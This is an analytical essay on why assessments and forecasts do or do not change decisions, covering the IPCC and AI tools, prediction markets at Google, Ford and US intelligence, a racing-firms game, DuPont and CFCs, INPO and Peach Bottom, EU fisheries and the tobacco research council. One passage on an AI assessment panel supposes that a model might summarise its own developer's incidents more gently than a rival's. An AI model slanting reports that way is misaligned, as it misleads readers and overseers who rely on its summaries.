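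Using a program to sort papers saves reading time but can lose important papers. Suppose a search finds 20,000 papers, of which 400 are relevant. A program that keeps 95% of the relevant papers and 10% of the others leaves the authors with 2,340 to read, a saving of 88%. It also discards 20 relevant ones. Little is lost if these resemble the 380 it kept, but they may be the papers that describe a new danger in unfamiliar terms. Checking 500 discarded papers at random would, on average, find fewer than one of the 20. A better test is to hide some unusual but important papers in the pile and see whether the program keeps them.

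Buck and colleagues describe four scenarios for what could happen when everyone else has these tools too, offered as thought experiments, not predictions. In one, groups with a political agenda use AI to produce "shadow" versions of IPCC reports from the same literature, and readers choose whichever they like best. In another, AI agents read and rewrite so much of the text that the IPCC's careful terms for uncertainty get lost. The IPCC could offer an official chatbot, but two officials asking it the same question might still get different answers. Even a chatbot that always gave the same answer could repeat the same mistake every time.

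Banning the tools would also have drawbacks. Buck and colleagues cite a survey in which non-native English speakers needed 91% more time to read scientific papers, so a ban would most disadvantage authors whom the IPCC has struggled to include. All four researchers have roles in the current assessment, and Geden is a vice-chair of the working group on mitigation, according to an earlier version of the article, *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025). Their roles make them well informed about how authors work, but perhaps also more attached to human deliberation than outsiders.

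An AI panel faces a further problem because the best tools come from the companies it assesses. A model's summary might describe its developer's incidents more gently than a rival's, and readers couldn't tell. The panel could run important searches and summaries on models from at least two developers, keep the records, and have a named author check every finding against the original papers. It could safely use the software to check for new studies every day, as long as people decide when to change the text.

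## Getting an assessment used inside an organisation

An assessment can be accurate, agreed and up to date without changing what its readers do. Uptake, the use of an assessment in a decision, is harder to achieve than citation or praise, and much harder to prove. Most of the evidence on what produces uptake comes from case studies of environmental assessments and from attempts to bring forecasts into companies and intelligence agencies.

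### What the environmental cases found

The Global Environmental Assessment project, which produced the book by Clark and colleagues, compared cases from climate change, biodiversity, acid rain and water management. Some researchers traced the effects of an assessment, while others started with decision-makers, such as farmers or coastal officials, and asked what information had reached them. The researchers looked for changes in beliefs, goals and institutions as well as in policies, because influence can take years to show. For example, projections of sea-level rise had little direct effect on coastal policy in Maine and Hawaii, but contributed to gradual changes in how both states dealt with the issue.

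The researchers' emphasis on process over the published report, and on salience, credibility and legitimacy, came from a first round of cases. They then looked for the three qualities in those same cases and some new ones, which is a reasonable way to develop an idea but a weak test of it. *Information as Influence* (2002), an earlier paper from the project by Clark, Mitchell and colleagues, said the three qualities determine whether an audience changes its decisions. The later book treats them as necessary but not sufficient, which is the safer reading.

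In one of the cases, some farmers in Zimbabwe used seasonal rainfall forecasts to decide what to plant, while others ignored them. A farmer who expects a dry season can choose a faster-growing seed, plant at a different time or use less fertiliser. But many did not trust the forecasts, as Patt explains in *Evaluating the value of seasonal climate forecasts for subsistence farmers*. After the 1997–98 season, it appeared that one forecast farmers saw as wrong could lower their trust for years.

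When Patt, Suarez and Gwata (2005) wrote *Effects of seasonal climate forecasts and participatory workshops among subsistence farmers*, nobody had shown that these farmers benefited from the forecasts. The researchers held short workshops before planting and, according to Science News' *Sow what?*, invited a randomly chosen cross-section of farmers in several villages. They explained what the forecast was based on and why it was uncertain, and discussed how farmers might respond. Farmers who attended were more likely to use the forecast.

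The effect on harvests is less certain. A university press text carried by NASA Earth Observatory credited workshop participants with yields 9.4% higher over two years, and 18.7% higher in a good year. Patt's own chart instead compares farmers who used the forecast with farmers who did not. It measures each farmer's yields against his or her past yields, which removes lasting differences in soil or skill. But the farmers chose whether to use the forecast, and those who did may have been putting more effort into that year's crop anyway. The study is therefore better evidence that explaining a forecast leads farmers to use it than that using it increases their harvests.

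Unlike a farmer using a forecast, a government acting on an assessment has to win over ministries and companies that expect to lose from the action. Liliana Andonova studied this problem in Poland and Bulgaria, which were bringing their air-quality laws into line with those of the European Union. The EU and the World Bank had commissioned assessments of what this would involve, and the two countries responded differently. According to Clark and colleagues' summary, she attributed the difference to how the assessors had worked, from data collection to the final report. She argued that parties with conflicting interests accept expert findings only if the experts consult them widely throughout.

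Stacy VanDeveer, who also worked on the project, gave a less flattering account of influence in *European Politics with a Scientific Face*. VanDeveer suggested that officials in Central and Eastern Europe read air pollution assessments mainly as a sign of where the most powerful European states were taking policy. Officials who wanted to stay on good terms with those states had reason to pay attention however the assessors had behaved. Both accounts may be partly right, but they lead to different advice. A new body should spend money on consultation if Andonova is right, but if VanDeveer is, it should first win the visible support of a few powerful governments, and consultation elsewhere will add less.

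### Whether the three qualities are any use

Several researchers have doubted that salience, credibility and legitimacy explain much. Heink, Marquard and colleagues (2015), in *Conceptualizing credibility, relevance and legitimacy for evaluating the effectiveness of science–policy interfaces*, call the concepts hazy and point out that people use them to mean different things. This makes them hard to measure. It also makes explanations based on them hard to refute, because anyone explaining why a government ignored a report can usually find one of the three that the report lacked.

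Another criticism is that the list reflects what scientists care about. *Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)* draws on more than seventy interviews with policymakers in urban water management and proposes four criteria instead: applicability, comprehensiveness, timing and accessibility. Applicability and timing are close to salience. Credibility and legitimacy have no obvious counterpart on the new list, perhaps because city water managers already know and trust the researchers they deal with. Governments that distrust each other's scientists, or companies assessed by an outsider, can't assume the same trust.

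The three qualities are still useful as a planning checklist, because a weakness in each needs a different fix. They are poor at explaining afterwards why an assessment succeeded, and a sponsor will learn more by asking users questions such as whether the report arrived before the decision and whether they could find the relevant finding in ten minutes.

### Prediction markets inside companies

Forecasts are a useful test of uptake because their accuracy can be measured separately from their use. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) examined internal markets at Google, Ford and a large basic materials company. Any Google employee could trade on whether the company would meet its quarterly goals. Ford used its markets to forecast how many vehicles it would sell each week and which new features would appeal to customers in focus groups. The materials company invited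 58 employees to forecast economic figures, commodity prices and political events.

The markets were more accurate than the experts at all three companies. Their mean squared error (the average of the squared misses) was about 26% lower at Ford, 27% lower at Google and 8 to 9% lower at the third company. Ford's result is the most impressive because the market beat a professional forecaster whose numbers guided production, but it is based on only 78 forecasts and could be due to chance. At Google and the third company, the "expert forecast" was usually the ranges that a knowledgeable employee had chosen when the organisers set up the market. Those employees may have tried less hard than Ford's forecaster.

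Traders in Google's internal prediction market were too optimistic, especially about whether projects would finish on time. People working on a project, and their friends, were more likely to bet on its success. New employees were also optimistic, and optimism rose for a day or so after Google's share price rose. More experienced traders profited by betting against these errors, and the bias had largely disappeared by the end of the period studied. An organisation that closes a market after a few disappointing months may therefore do so just before it becomes useful.

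A few signs suggest that managers acted on the prices. At a company-wide meeting, a Google executive said that the company had failed for six quarters to hire a senior leader for a new project, and that traders had clearly predicted this. Management changed its plans for the team and made the hire that quarter. Ford said in 2011 that trading had led it to decide against a bicycle carrier and an in-car vacuum cleaner. Those prices came from its market on new features, the least accurate market in the study. But that market's prices were too optimistic, so a low price was still a good reason to drop a feature.

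These are anecdotes, and Cowgill had helped create Google's markets as an employee. He and Zitzewitz had hoped to choose at random which goals got a market and see whether those goals turned out differently. They gave up because there were too few goals to detect an effect of any plausible size.

The companies later dropped the markets. Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* describes the record of corporate markets, at Google and elsewhere, as mixed. Cowgill and Zitzewitz knew of four other cases, each at a different company, in which senior managers had shut down or restricted a market after it forecast trouble with a project. One of those projects later failed very publicly.

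Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest several reasons why a manager might close an internal prediction market. A market price gives the board an early measure of a project that would otherwise be judged only after launch. If the executives already know about the problem, the market mainly spreads the news to everyone else, and staff who expect failure may work less hard. A forecast that an important product will fail can also be inside information, which limits who may trade the company's shares. Google avoided markets on advertising revenue for this reason. A manager can have any of these reasons without doubting the forecast, so a better scoring record would not win them over and might make them more anxious to close the market.

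### Forecasts that intelligence agencies didn't use

From 2010 to 2020, American intelligence agencies had a prediction market on their classified network, which collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people. They also paid for the forecasting tournament that the Good Judgment Project won. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) examines why almost none of this work reached intelligence reports. One official estimated that finished reports had cited the market 10 to 20 times in total. Nobody interviewed for the paper knew of any attempt to include the type of poll used in the tournament in a finished report.

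They interviewed 25 national security professionals, who ranged from regional analysts to a national security adviser, and sorted the answers under five explanations:

| Explanation | Share of interviewees | What they meant |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | Analysts gained nothing by using the forecasts, and no office was responsible for them |
| Lack of interest | 56% | Decision-makers did not see how a probability helped them to act |
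| Doubts about accuracy | 48% | Analysts and readers did not know the platforms' record |
| Difficulty of use | 8% | Busy analysts had no time to try a new tool |
| Lack of transparency | 8% | People distrusted an unfamiliar method |

The lack of an owner is the best documented of these. One interviewee said, "When everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible." The National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for the whole intelligence community, took over the market for a time and then handed it back to IARPA, which had helped to launch it. IARPA's leaders decided that running an established system was not a research agency's job, and the money ran out in 2020.

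Analysts also had reasons to avoid the market. It gave junior and senior analysts' views equal standing, and it kept a record of who had been wrong. One analyst had thought it was a pastime for colleagues without a real job. Several interviewees thought a senior official who asked to see the forecasts could change this, because analysts write what their most important readers want. That is plausible, but the official could leave or lose interest, so making the forecasts part of an office's written duties would last longer.

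Sixty percent of the interviewees would require analysts to mention a relevant crowd forecast and explain any disagreement with it. Opponents expected analysts to treat this as a formality. A rule that applied only to a few kinds of judgement, and only when the analyst's forecast differed greatly from the crowd's, might avoid that.

The percentages in the table are less exact than they look. They come mainly from answers to a question about how to make future forecasting programmes permanent, rather than why the old ones failed. Samotin and colleagues counted an explanation if any one of the three saw it in an answer. They found most interviewees through their own contacts in forecasting and research. People who had never heard of the market might have given other reasons, including that they didn't know it existed.

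The study also assumes that the agencies neglected something better than what they had. Stastny and Lehner (2018) found the market more accurate than traditional intelligence reports. But the reports mostly used words such as "likely", so five other analysts had to read them and guess the intended probabilities. Mandel (2019) replied that it was too soon to tell whether the market was more accurate. If he is right, the analysts who saw little added value in the market were less unreasonable than its supporters believe. *Collaborative Intelligence*, a later Federation of American Scientists proposal to bring crowd forecasting back, opens with the claim that slightly better forecasts would be worth tens of billions of dollars. They would be worth that only if somebody used them, and the interviews suggest that better forecasts alone would not have changed much.

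### The 2026 dispute over forecasting

In 2026 a forecaster who had spent about a year at the top of the rankings on Manifold, an online prediction market, called on donors to stop funding forecasting. Many of these donors belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to wherever it does the most good. He estimated that they had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. He could point to other grants that had got hens out of cages and families out of poverty, but not to a decision that forecasting had clearly improved. He thought people kept funding it because it was an enjoyable game that felt like work.

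A former senior adviser at the British Treasury, who now runs a forecasting organisation, believed in the method but thought its supporters were answering questions that no official had asked. In his experience, senior officials often did not know which risks to examine, so help choosing the question was more useful to them than a precise answer. A minister's private office was likely to send back a bare percentage as too technical. He found forecasts most useful when two people in a meeting discovered that their probabilities were 40 percentage points apart and had to explain why. He wanted donors to spend less on platforms and more on working inside government, which is what his own organisation does.

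In reply to the first critic, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute conceded that forecasting's impact had been far from what he had hoped, that experts and superforecasters had often underestimated AI, and that conditional forecasts were still difficult to fit to what decision-makers needed. But he argued that the fair comparison was with think tanks and research groups, whose influence is also diffuse and hard to measure.

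His evidence was of three kinds, which deserve different weights. The first kind was private. He said the institute had advised senior American national security officials and government agencies, and had informed AI companies' safety policies, but that confidentiality prevented him from giving details. The institute had shown case studies to its funders. Those claims may well be true, but outsiders can't check them, and the funders had already decided once that the work was worth paying for.

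The second kind was public citation, for example in the *International AI Safety Report* and in newspapers. This shows that people found the forecasts respectable enough to quote, but not that the forecasts changed anyone's decisions.

Only one of his examples was a named decision with a public record. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, had invited proposals for better tests of AI, and its public announcement cited the institute's 2022 tournament. Forecasters in the tournament had predicted that AI would soon do so well on most existing tests that the tests would stop being informative. The chief executive said he had been told that the tournament played a part in the funder's decision. This is modest evidence that the tournament was used, and an outsider could check it by asking the funder, which isn't possible for most of the other claims.

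Even when a forecast is known to have influenced an organisation, the influence may not have been good. One reader objected that superforecasters had been far too relaxed about the danger of extinction, so a company that listened to them might have become less careful. Whether or not the objection is fair, it is a reason to ask what a forecast changed, as well as whether it had any effect.

The first critic has shown that there is little public proof that forecasting is useful. It may still be useful, because much good advice leaves no public trace. But although the field scores every forecast precisely, it has kept surprisingly poor records of how people used the forecasts, and after this much spending it is fair to expect better. Until those records exist, a new body should not justify a forecasting platform by its accuracy alone.

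### Making a decision depend on the assessment

A body that wants its work used can start by finding a decision that somebody has to make by a known date. It then agrees with that person what result would change the decision, explains the finding as well as stating it, and writes down what happened. The whole record can fit on one page. Here is an invented example for a health ministry worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks:

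| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to require offline backups in all public hospitals |
| Owner and date | Head of hospital security, by 30 June |
| Choice without the assessment | No requirement |
| Result that would change it | More than a 12% chance of a major attack next year |
| Forecast | 9%, with individual forecasts from 4% to 20% |
| Main reasons | AI tools find weaknesses faster, but most hospitals have fixed the commonest ones |
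| What the owner did | Kept the rules unchanged and asked for a new forecast in three months |

The 12% is the backups' cost, $12 million a year, divided by the $100 million of damage they would prevent in a major attack. Calculating this threshold first also shows how accurate the probability estimate has to be. One interviewee in American intelligence said that high-stakes choices rarely depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. That is true here because both figures justify the backups. But the difference between 9% and 15% would change the decision, so the organisers could focus on distinguishing between those.

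The case for naming a decision and an owner is fairly strong, though nobody has tested it in an experiment. The intelligence market had forecasts but no owner, and the Global Biodiversity Assessment had no audience that wanted its findings. Ford's market on features made errors, but it informed a choice the company had to make anyway. These cases differ in many other ways, but all three support naming a decision and an owner, which takes almost no effort. If the body can't find anyone willing to put their name in the second row, it learns that the forecast may go unused before paying for it.

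The case for agreeing the threshold beforehand rests mostly on logic, as none of these studies compared organisations that did it with organisations that didn't. The four companies that shut or restricted their markets after bad news suggest why it might help, since a manager who has promised in writing to act on a bad forecast will find it more awkward to suppress one. But the same manager may refuse to promise anything, or set the threshold so high that no forecast could reach it. The body should therefore ask for the reasoning behind the number. It should also let the owner depart from the threshold for a stated reason, because few ministers would sign a rule that bound them completely.

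The evidence is strongest for giving reasons with the numbers, because the workshops in Zimbabwe invited farmers at random. But it comes from farmers rather than ministries, and the workshops combined explanation, discussion and practical advice, so we can't tell which of these made the difference. The intelligence interviews offer less support, since only 8% of interviewees blamed the platforms' failure on a lack of transparency. When asked what a report should include, though, many wanted to see the methods, the forecasters' records or the evidence. Reasons probably help mainly readers who already have a decision to make.

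There is no direct evidence that recording the outcome makes anyone more likely to use the next assessment. It could even put people off, since some analysts feared a permanent list of their mistakes. The record should therefore describe what the organisation decided and leave out individual forecasters' scores. It mainly benefits the assessment body, which can use it to show a sceptical funder what its work has changed. If the decision is secret, the organisation and the assessment body can agree on a date for releasing the record, or let an outsider read it and publish a short statement of whether the assessment made a difference.

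## When competing companies act on a shared finding

A company may believe a finding, assign someone to act on it, and still do nothing, because it would lose business to rivals if it acted alone. If its rivals reason the same way, a whole industry can accept an assessment and still not act on it. A simple example shows when a shared finding can change this.

### A two-firm example

Suppose two firms are developing the same dangerous product. Each can race to launch it or hold back until it is safer. If both hold back, neither gains or loses anything. A firm that races alone gains 10, two firms that race together gain 4 each, and a firm that holds back while the other races loses 3. If either firm races, there is also some chance of a disaster that costs each of them 200. Subtracting the expected cost of the disaster gives these results for a firm:

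| Chance of disaster | Both hold back | Both race | It races alone | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0 | −2 | 4 | −9 |
| 10% | 0 | −16 | −10 | −23 |

At 3%, a firm does better by racing, whatever its rival does. A firm that races earns 4 instead of 0 if its rival holds back, and loses 2 instead of 9 if its rival races. Both firms therefore race and lose 2 each, though both would prefer that neither raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Better evidence for the 3% figure would not help, because the firms already believe it.

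At 10%, a firm that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too, since racing alone would leave it 10 worse off. But if it expects the rival to race, it should still race, because its own restraint would not remove the danger. Each firm's best choice now depends on whether it trusts the other to hold back. This change happens at 5%, where the expected loss from the disaster equals the 10 that a firm gains by racing alone. An assessment that raises both firms' estimates from 4% to 6% therefore makes restraint possible, but one that raises them from 3% to 4% does not.

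Just above 5%, a firm still has to trust its rival a lot before holding back. At 6%, it should hold back only if it is more than 78% sure that its rival will too. At 10%, that threshold falls to 41%, and at 20% to 19%. Holding back is harder to justify when there are more rivals. If a firm has three, each independently 80% likely to hold back, the chance that all three will is only about half.

Each firm also has to know what the other believes. If one firm puts the risk at 10% and the other at 3%, the second will race, and the first will race too if it knows this. An assessor who briefs each firm in private might convince both without either knowing that the other is convinced. Publishing the finding helps, and so does presenting it to both chief executives in the same room.

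A regulator can change firms' incentives without changing their beliefs. At 3%, a fine of more than 4 for racing would make restraint worthwhile for a firm that trusted its rival, and a fine of more than 7 would make it worthwhile even for a firm that did not. Liability also matters, because a firm that cared only about its own profits would race at any probability of disaster if the public bore the full loss of 200.

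Real firms deal with each other for years and can respond if a rival cheats, which makes restraint easier than in this example. But each firm may think its own product is safer than its rival's, and then a warning about the industry as a whole will not persuade either firm.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In the example, both firms know the chance of disaster, but often nobody knows how far an industry can go before the danger becomes serious. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an experiment on how this uncertainty affects cooperation. The participants were 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, in groups of ten.

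Each student could contribute up to 20 poker chips, of which the first ten cost 10 cents each and the rest €1 each. Every chip paid five cents to each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost a further sum, usually €15. Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding. Ten groups played each version of the game:

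| Threshold | Loss per student | Groups that avoided the loss | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 chips | €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| 150 chips | €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| 100 to 200 chips | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| 100 to 200 chips | €10 to €20 | 0 of 10 | 80 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference, but cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain. When the threshold was known to be 150 chips, a student whose 15 chips brought the group's total to 150 paid €6 to avoid losing €15. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip in that range cut the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. A €1 chip therefore returned only 20 cents to the student who bought it, including the five-cent payment, but was worth €2 to the group.

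The students also broke their pledges more often when the threshold was uncertain. When they knew both the threshold and the loss, 98% contributed at least what they had pledged. When only the threshold was uncertain, they pledged slightly more on average, but 82% contributed less than they had pledged.

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) then examined how narrow the range has to be. A student who withholds one €1 chip loses a five-cent payment, for a net saving of 95 cents, but raises the expected loss by €15 divided by the width of the range. Withholding the chip therefore pays once the range is wider than 15 / 0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

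The results fitted this prediction well. With a range of 145 to 155, four groups out of ten were certain to avoid the loss, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. With a range of 140 to 160, every group failed, even though narrowing an estimate from 100 units to 20 would be a major advance in most sciences.

The players were students who played for a few euros and played the real game only once. They couldn't punish anyone who broke a pledge, whereas companies and governments sometimes can. In a related experiment, groups coped better with an uncertain threshold when members signalled early that they would contribute and shared the cost fairly. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* adds that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none, so a vague warning is better than no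 warning.

An assessment body should spend more effort on finding where a danger begins than on estimating its exact severity. If it can't locate that point precisely enough, governments can create another reason to cooperate. Barrett and Dannenberg's example is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, which restricted trade with countries that stayed out. A country that expected to lose more from those restrictions than it would gain by staying out had a reason to join, whatever it believed about the risk to the ozone layer.

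### DuPont and the ozone layer

In 1974 two chemists proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making them if credible evidence showed a threat to health. It then resisted regulation for about a decade. In 1986, a year after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, DuPont supported international limits. The Montreal Protocol required a 50% cut in production over roughly a decade.

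DuPont's last reversal took less than three weeks. On 22 February 1988, three senators challenged the company to keep its old promise. The Los Angeles Times article *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer* reports that DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on 4 March that the evidence did not yet call for dramatic cuts. On 15 March, the Ozone Trends Panel, an international team assembled by NASA, reported that ozone over populated parts of the northern hemisphere had fallen by up to 3% since 1969, and by more in winter. On 24 March, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs altogether.

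DuPont credited the science, and the dates give that claim some support, because no new substitute or law appeared between the two letters. The company was also unusually well placed to get the finding to its managers. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that Mack McFarland, a DuPont atmospheric scientist, was the Trends Panel's only industry member. As soon as the panel reported, he and a colleague recommended ending almost all production, and senior management agreed within a week.

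But Maxwell and Briscoe think the important decision came in 1986. DuPont's main CFCs had not been very profitable since the late 1970s, when consumers and regulators turned against aerosols and left American producers with too many factories. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies could make them. Customers wouldn't pay that price while CFCs were available, so DuPont needed governments to restrict CFCs before it could sell the substitutes. Many users could tolerate the higher price because the chemical was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator.

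By 1986 DuPont's environmental manager thought strict American rules were inevitable, so the company could expect regulation even if it did nothing. A treaty would bind European producers too, and DuPont wanted assurance that it would give them no advantage. Each side could accept much of the science and still suspect the other's motives. The Europeans suspected that DuPont had proposed limits because it had secretly made a breakthrough in substitutes.

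Smith (1998) adds reasons to doubt that DuPont simply followed the evidence. CFCs made up only about 2% of its sales, so it gave up little by abandoning them. Its spending on substitutes did not reach its normal level for research until 1988, after governments had signed the treaty. It was still making some CFCs in 1995, saying that governments and customers needed them.

Substitutes and regulation probably made a phase-out acceptable to DuPont, and the Trends Panel's 1988 findings probably determined when the company announced it. These influences can't be fully separated, because DuPont's managers knew that the findings would also lead to tighter rules. By then there was also some advantage in leaving first. DuPont's head of external affairs warned colleagues that if they waited, another producer would announce its withdrawal and get the credit. New findings affected the timetable again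 in 1991, when a United Nations assessment reported faster ozone loss and DuPont brought its deadline for CFCs forward to 1996, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991).

### Engineers who judged what could be replaced

The Trends Panel could report how much ozone had been lost, but not whether a factory could clean circuit boards without CFCs. *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes two earlier American attempts to answer such questions, both 1979 studies that consulted industry. One concluded that the United States could cut CFC use by at most 25% at any price, and the other put the limit at 50%. People who wanted larger cuts didn't have the technical knowledge to show that these figures were too low.

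The treaty's technology panel, which began work in late 1988, reached a very different conclusion. It found that the world could cut its use of the five controlled CFCs by 95 to 98% by 2000, according to UNEP's *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989). The panel's 110 authors came from 22 countries and worked in five groups, covering refrigeration, foams, solvents, aerosols and fire extinguishers. Most came from companies that used the chemicals. CFC producers could not take part until 1990, because negotiators distrusted them after years of obstruction.

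The panel reached this figure by judging one use at a time:

| Use | What the panel thought feasible |
|---|---|
| Aerosols | Replacement with existing options, except in some medical and minor products |
| Foams | A cut of 60 to 70% by 1993 and almost complete replacement by 1995 |
| Cleaning solvents | Complete replacement by 2000, by many different methods |
| Refrigeration and air conditioning | New designs for many uses, but up to 15 to 20 years to replace all existing equipment |
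| Halons in fire extinguishers | A cut of 50 to 60% by 1997, mainly by saving them for essential uses |

A manufacturer could check the line that applied to its own factory, which it could not do with a single percentage for the whole economy. The panel also stated what its judgement depended on. Some of the new chemicals still needed at least two more years of safety tests, and others later faced restrictions because they also damaged ozone, though less than CFCs did.

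Companies lent engineers to the groups because the treaty already required a 50% cut and they expected more. The groups helped them with a problem that even large firms struggled to solve alone, and protected them from antitrust law while they worked on it. The members had overlapping expertise but different commercial interests, so an engineer who exaggerated the merits of one method faced others who could spot the exaggeration and whose companies sold something else. Many of the engineers later persuaded their peers to switch, so the assessment increased the reductions it was supposed to estimate.

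The 1979 studies had no such treaty behind them. According to the same article, even the later panel did weaker work when participants thought they could block further controls. An AI body that wants good engineers from competing developers should therefore not expect much from an invitation alone. The body will probably do better after a government has announced a requirement, when the engineers' employers need to know how to meet it.

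The article also points out that an assessment can help when a safer technology is only slightly more expensive but no firm wants to adopt it first. If a few companies dominate the market and customers can't buy elsewhere, the companies can switch together at little cost. The assessors then have to identify the technology and help the firms agree on a date for the switch.

### Nuclear operators and Peach Bottom

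The Three Mile Island accident made American nuclear operators worry about one another's conduct as well as their own, because a second serious accident at any company's plant could have turned the public against all of them. The political scientist Joseph Rees later called them "hostages of each other". By the end of 1979, the operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

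The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams that include experienced staff from other companies to inspect each plant about every two years. They watch people work, compare what they see with the industry's best practice and give the plant a grade. INPO reports the results to the plant's chief executive and has also shown executives one another's grades at a private annual meeting. The industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. If the damages from an accident exceed the first layer of insurance, the law requires the owners of all the large reactors to contribute.

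Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania owned by Philadelphia Electric, shows how far this pressure could reach. After an evaluation in late 1985, INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company's chairman and called the plant's standards "unacceptably low", according to a chronology by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. The chronology lists 431 shortcomings, 141 of them in staff performance.

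More than a year later, on 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) blames inattentive operators, and managers who failed to identify and correct the problem. Some operators had been asleep. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*, the NRC proposed its largest fine until then, $1.25 million, for the company, and smaller fines for 33 operators.

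Even then the company was slow to accept how serious its problems were. In January 1988, Pate wrote to the company again about the plant's history and its "serious performance problems". Philadelphia Electric forwarded the letter to the NRC with a note, signed by its president, saying that the letter raised no new substantive issues. Within months, both the president and the chairman had left. NRC staff recorded that the company produced a full plan, with new managers and stronger oversight, only after "considerable prodding" by the NRC and other outside organisations.

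INPO identified the trouble early, but its first warning did not fix it. Its second had more effect, but by then the plant was already shut down. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* put the cost of the shutdown at about $250 million, including the plant's share of the fine. Peer pressure seems to have helped remove the executives, but only after the regulator had made it expensive to keep them. American plants became much more reliable over the following decades. INPO probably deserves some credit, but the NRC was also tightening its rules, and owners earned more from plants that ran without interruption.

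INPO's secrecy also has a drawback, because people living near Peach Bottom could not read the early warning and demand that somebody act on it. On the other hand, executives may speak more frankly in a closed meeting, and they find it hard to tell peers who run the same kind of plant that a problem is normal.

### Fishing above the scientific advice

Competing decision-makers may not follow shared advice even when it is credible, as European fisheries show. Each year, scientists at the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea advise on how much of each stock fleets can safely catch, and European Union ministers then set the limits. In a 2016 paper in *Marine Policy*, Griffin Carpenter and colleagues found that between 2001 and 2015, ministers set limits that were on average 20% above the advice, and exceeded it for about seven stocks in ten.

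The rules for sharing the catch encourage this. Each country has a largely fixed percentage of each stock, so a minister who wants more fish for the national fleet has to ask for a higher total catch. Voters in the country's ports benefit that year, while the damage comes later and affects every fleet that uses the stock.

Fisheries also have the kind of uncertain threshold that the students in Magdeburg failed to handle. Barrett and Dannenberg cite fisheries as an example because many species have a critical minimum population whose size nobody knows. Catches can also stay high while a stock collapses, if the remaining fish gather in dense shoals or boats get better at finding them. This happened off Newfoundland, where scientists had overestimated the cod stock before it collapsed in the early 1990s.

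Some of the ministers' decisions were less reckless than the average suggests. When several species swim together, a zero limit for one can close a fishery for the others, and advice about a single stock doesn't settle how much hardship is justified to protect it. But these difficulties don't explain why the errors so consistently favoured the fleets. The average excess shrank over the period, which shows that ministers could move closer to the advice, though they still often exceeded it.

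### A shared body built to delay action

Companies can also use a shared scientific body to avoid acting. In December 1953, after experiments had linked cigarette tar to cancer in mice, the heads of the main American tobacco companies met in New York to plan a joint response. The following month, they ran advertisements in more than 400 newspapers announcing the Tobacco Industry Research Committee (renamed the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964) and promising to help with research into "all phases of tobacco use and health".

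The Council for Tobacco Research, funded by cigarette companies, looked much like an independent scientific body. It had a board of outside scientists, gave grants to respected universities and paid for a good deal of sound research. But much of the work had little to do with whether smoking caused disease, and industry lawyers helped choose some of the projects. The council's existence let the companies say for decades that the question was still open. It closed under the companies' 1998 settlement with American states. In 2006 a federal judge found that the companies had conspired to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking.

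The cigarette companies had solved their problem of trust, but they used that trust to avoid competing on safety. Any one of them could have gained customers by advertising that its cigarettes were safer, but it would have been admitting that the others were dangerous. By supporting one council and one public position, the companies reassured each other that none of them would do this. Smokers suffered most of the harm from the disease, so better evidence gave the companies little reason to change until lawsuits made them pay.

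Industry funding isn't enough to identify a body of this kind, since nuclear operators pay for INPO and CFC producers paid for useful research on the atmosphere. Better signs are whether the body has to answer a stated question by a stated date, and what its sponsors have promised to do about the answer. DuPont's promise from the 1970s was vague about what would count as credible evidence, but the three senators could still try to hold the company to it. The tobacco council could keep asking for more research indefinitely.

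### Where firms acted

Four conditions help to explain the difference between these cases:

| Case | Cheap alternative | Credible regulator | Shared liability | Peer pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Yes, for many uses | Yes | Little | Towards a phase-out, once DuPont moved |
| Nuclear plants | Yes, since better discipline cost less than a shutdown | Yes | Strong | Towards safety |
| European fisheries | Often no | Weak, since ministers also spoke for the fleets | Fleets shared the later losses | Towards higher catches |
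| Tobacco | No | Weak for decades | Little until the lawsuits of the 1990s | Towards silence |

Firms acted where they had both an affordable alternative and a regulator they expected to enforce the rules. Four cases are too few to tell which of these mattered more, and there may be exceptions elsewhere. CFC producers acted without much shared liability, so it was not essential, though it can still be powerful where a government can create it. Peer pressure existed in every case, so a sponsor should ask what the peers want before relying on it.

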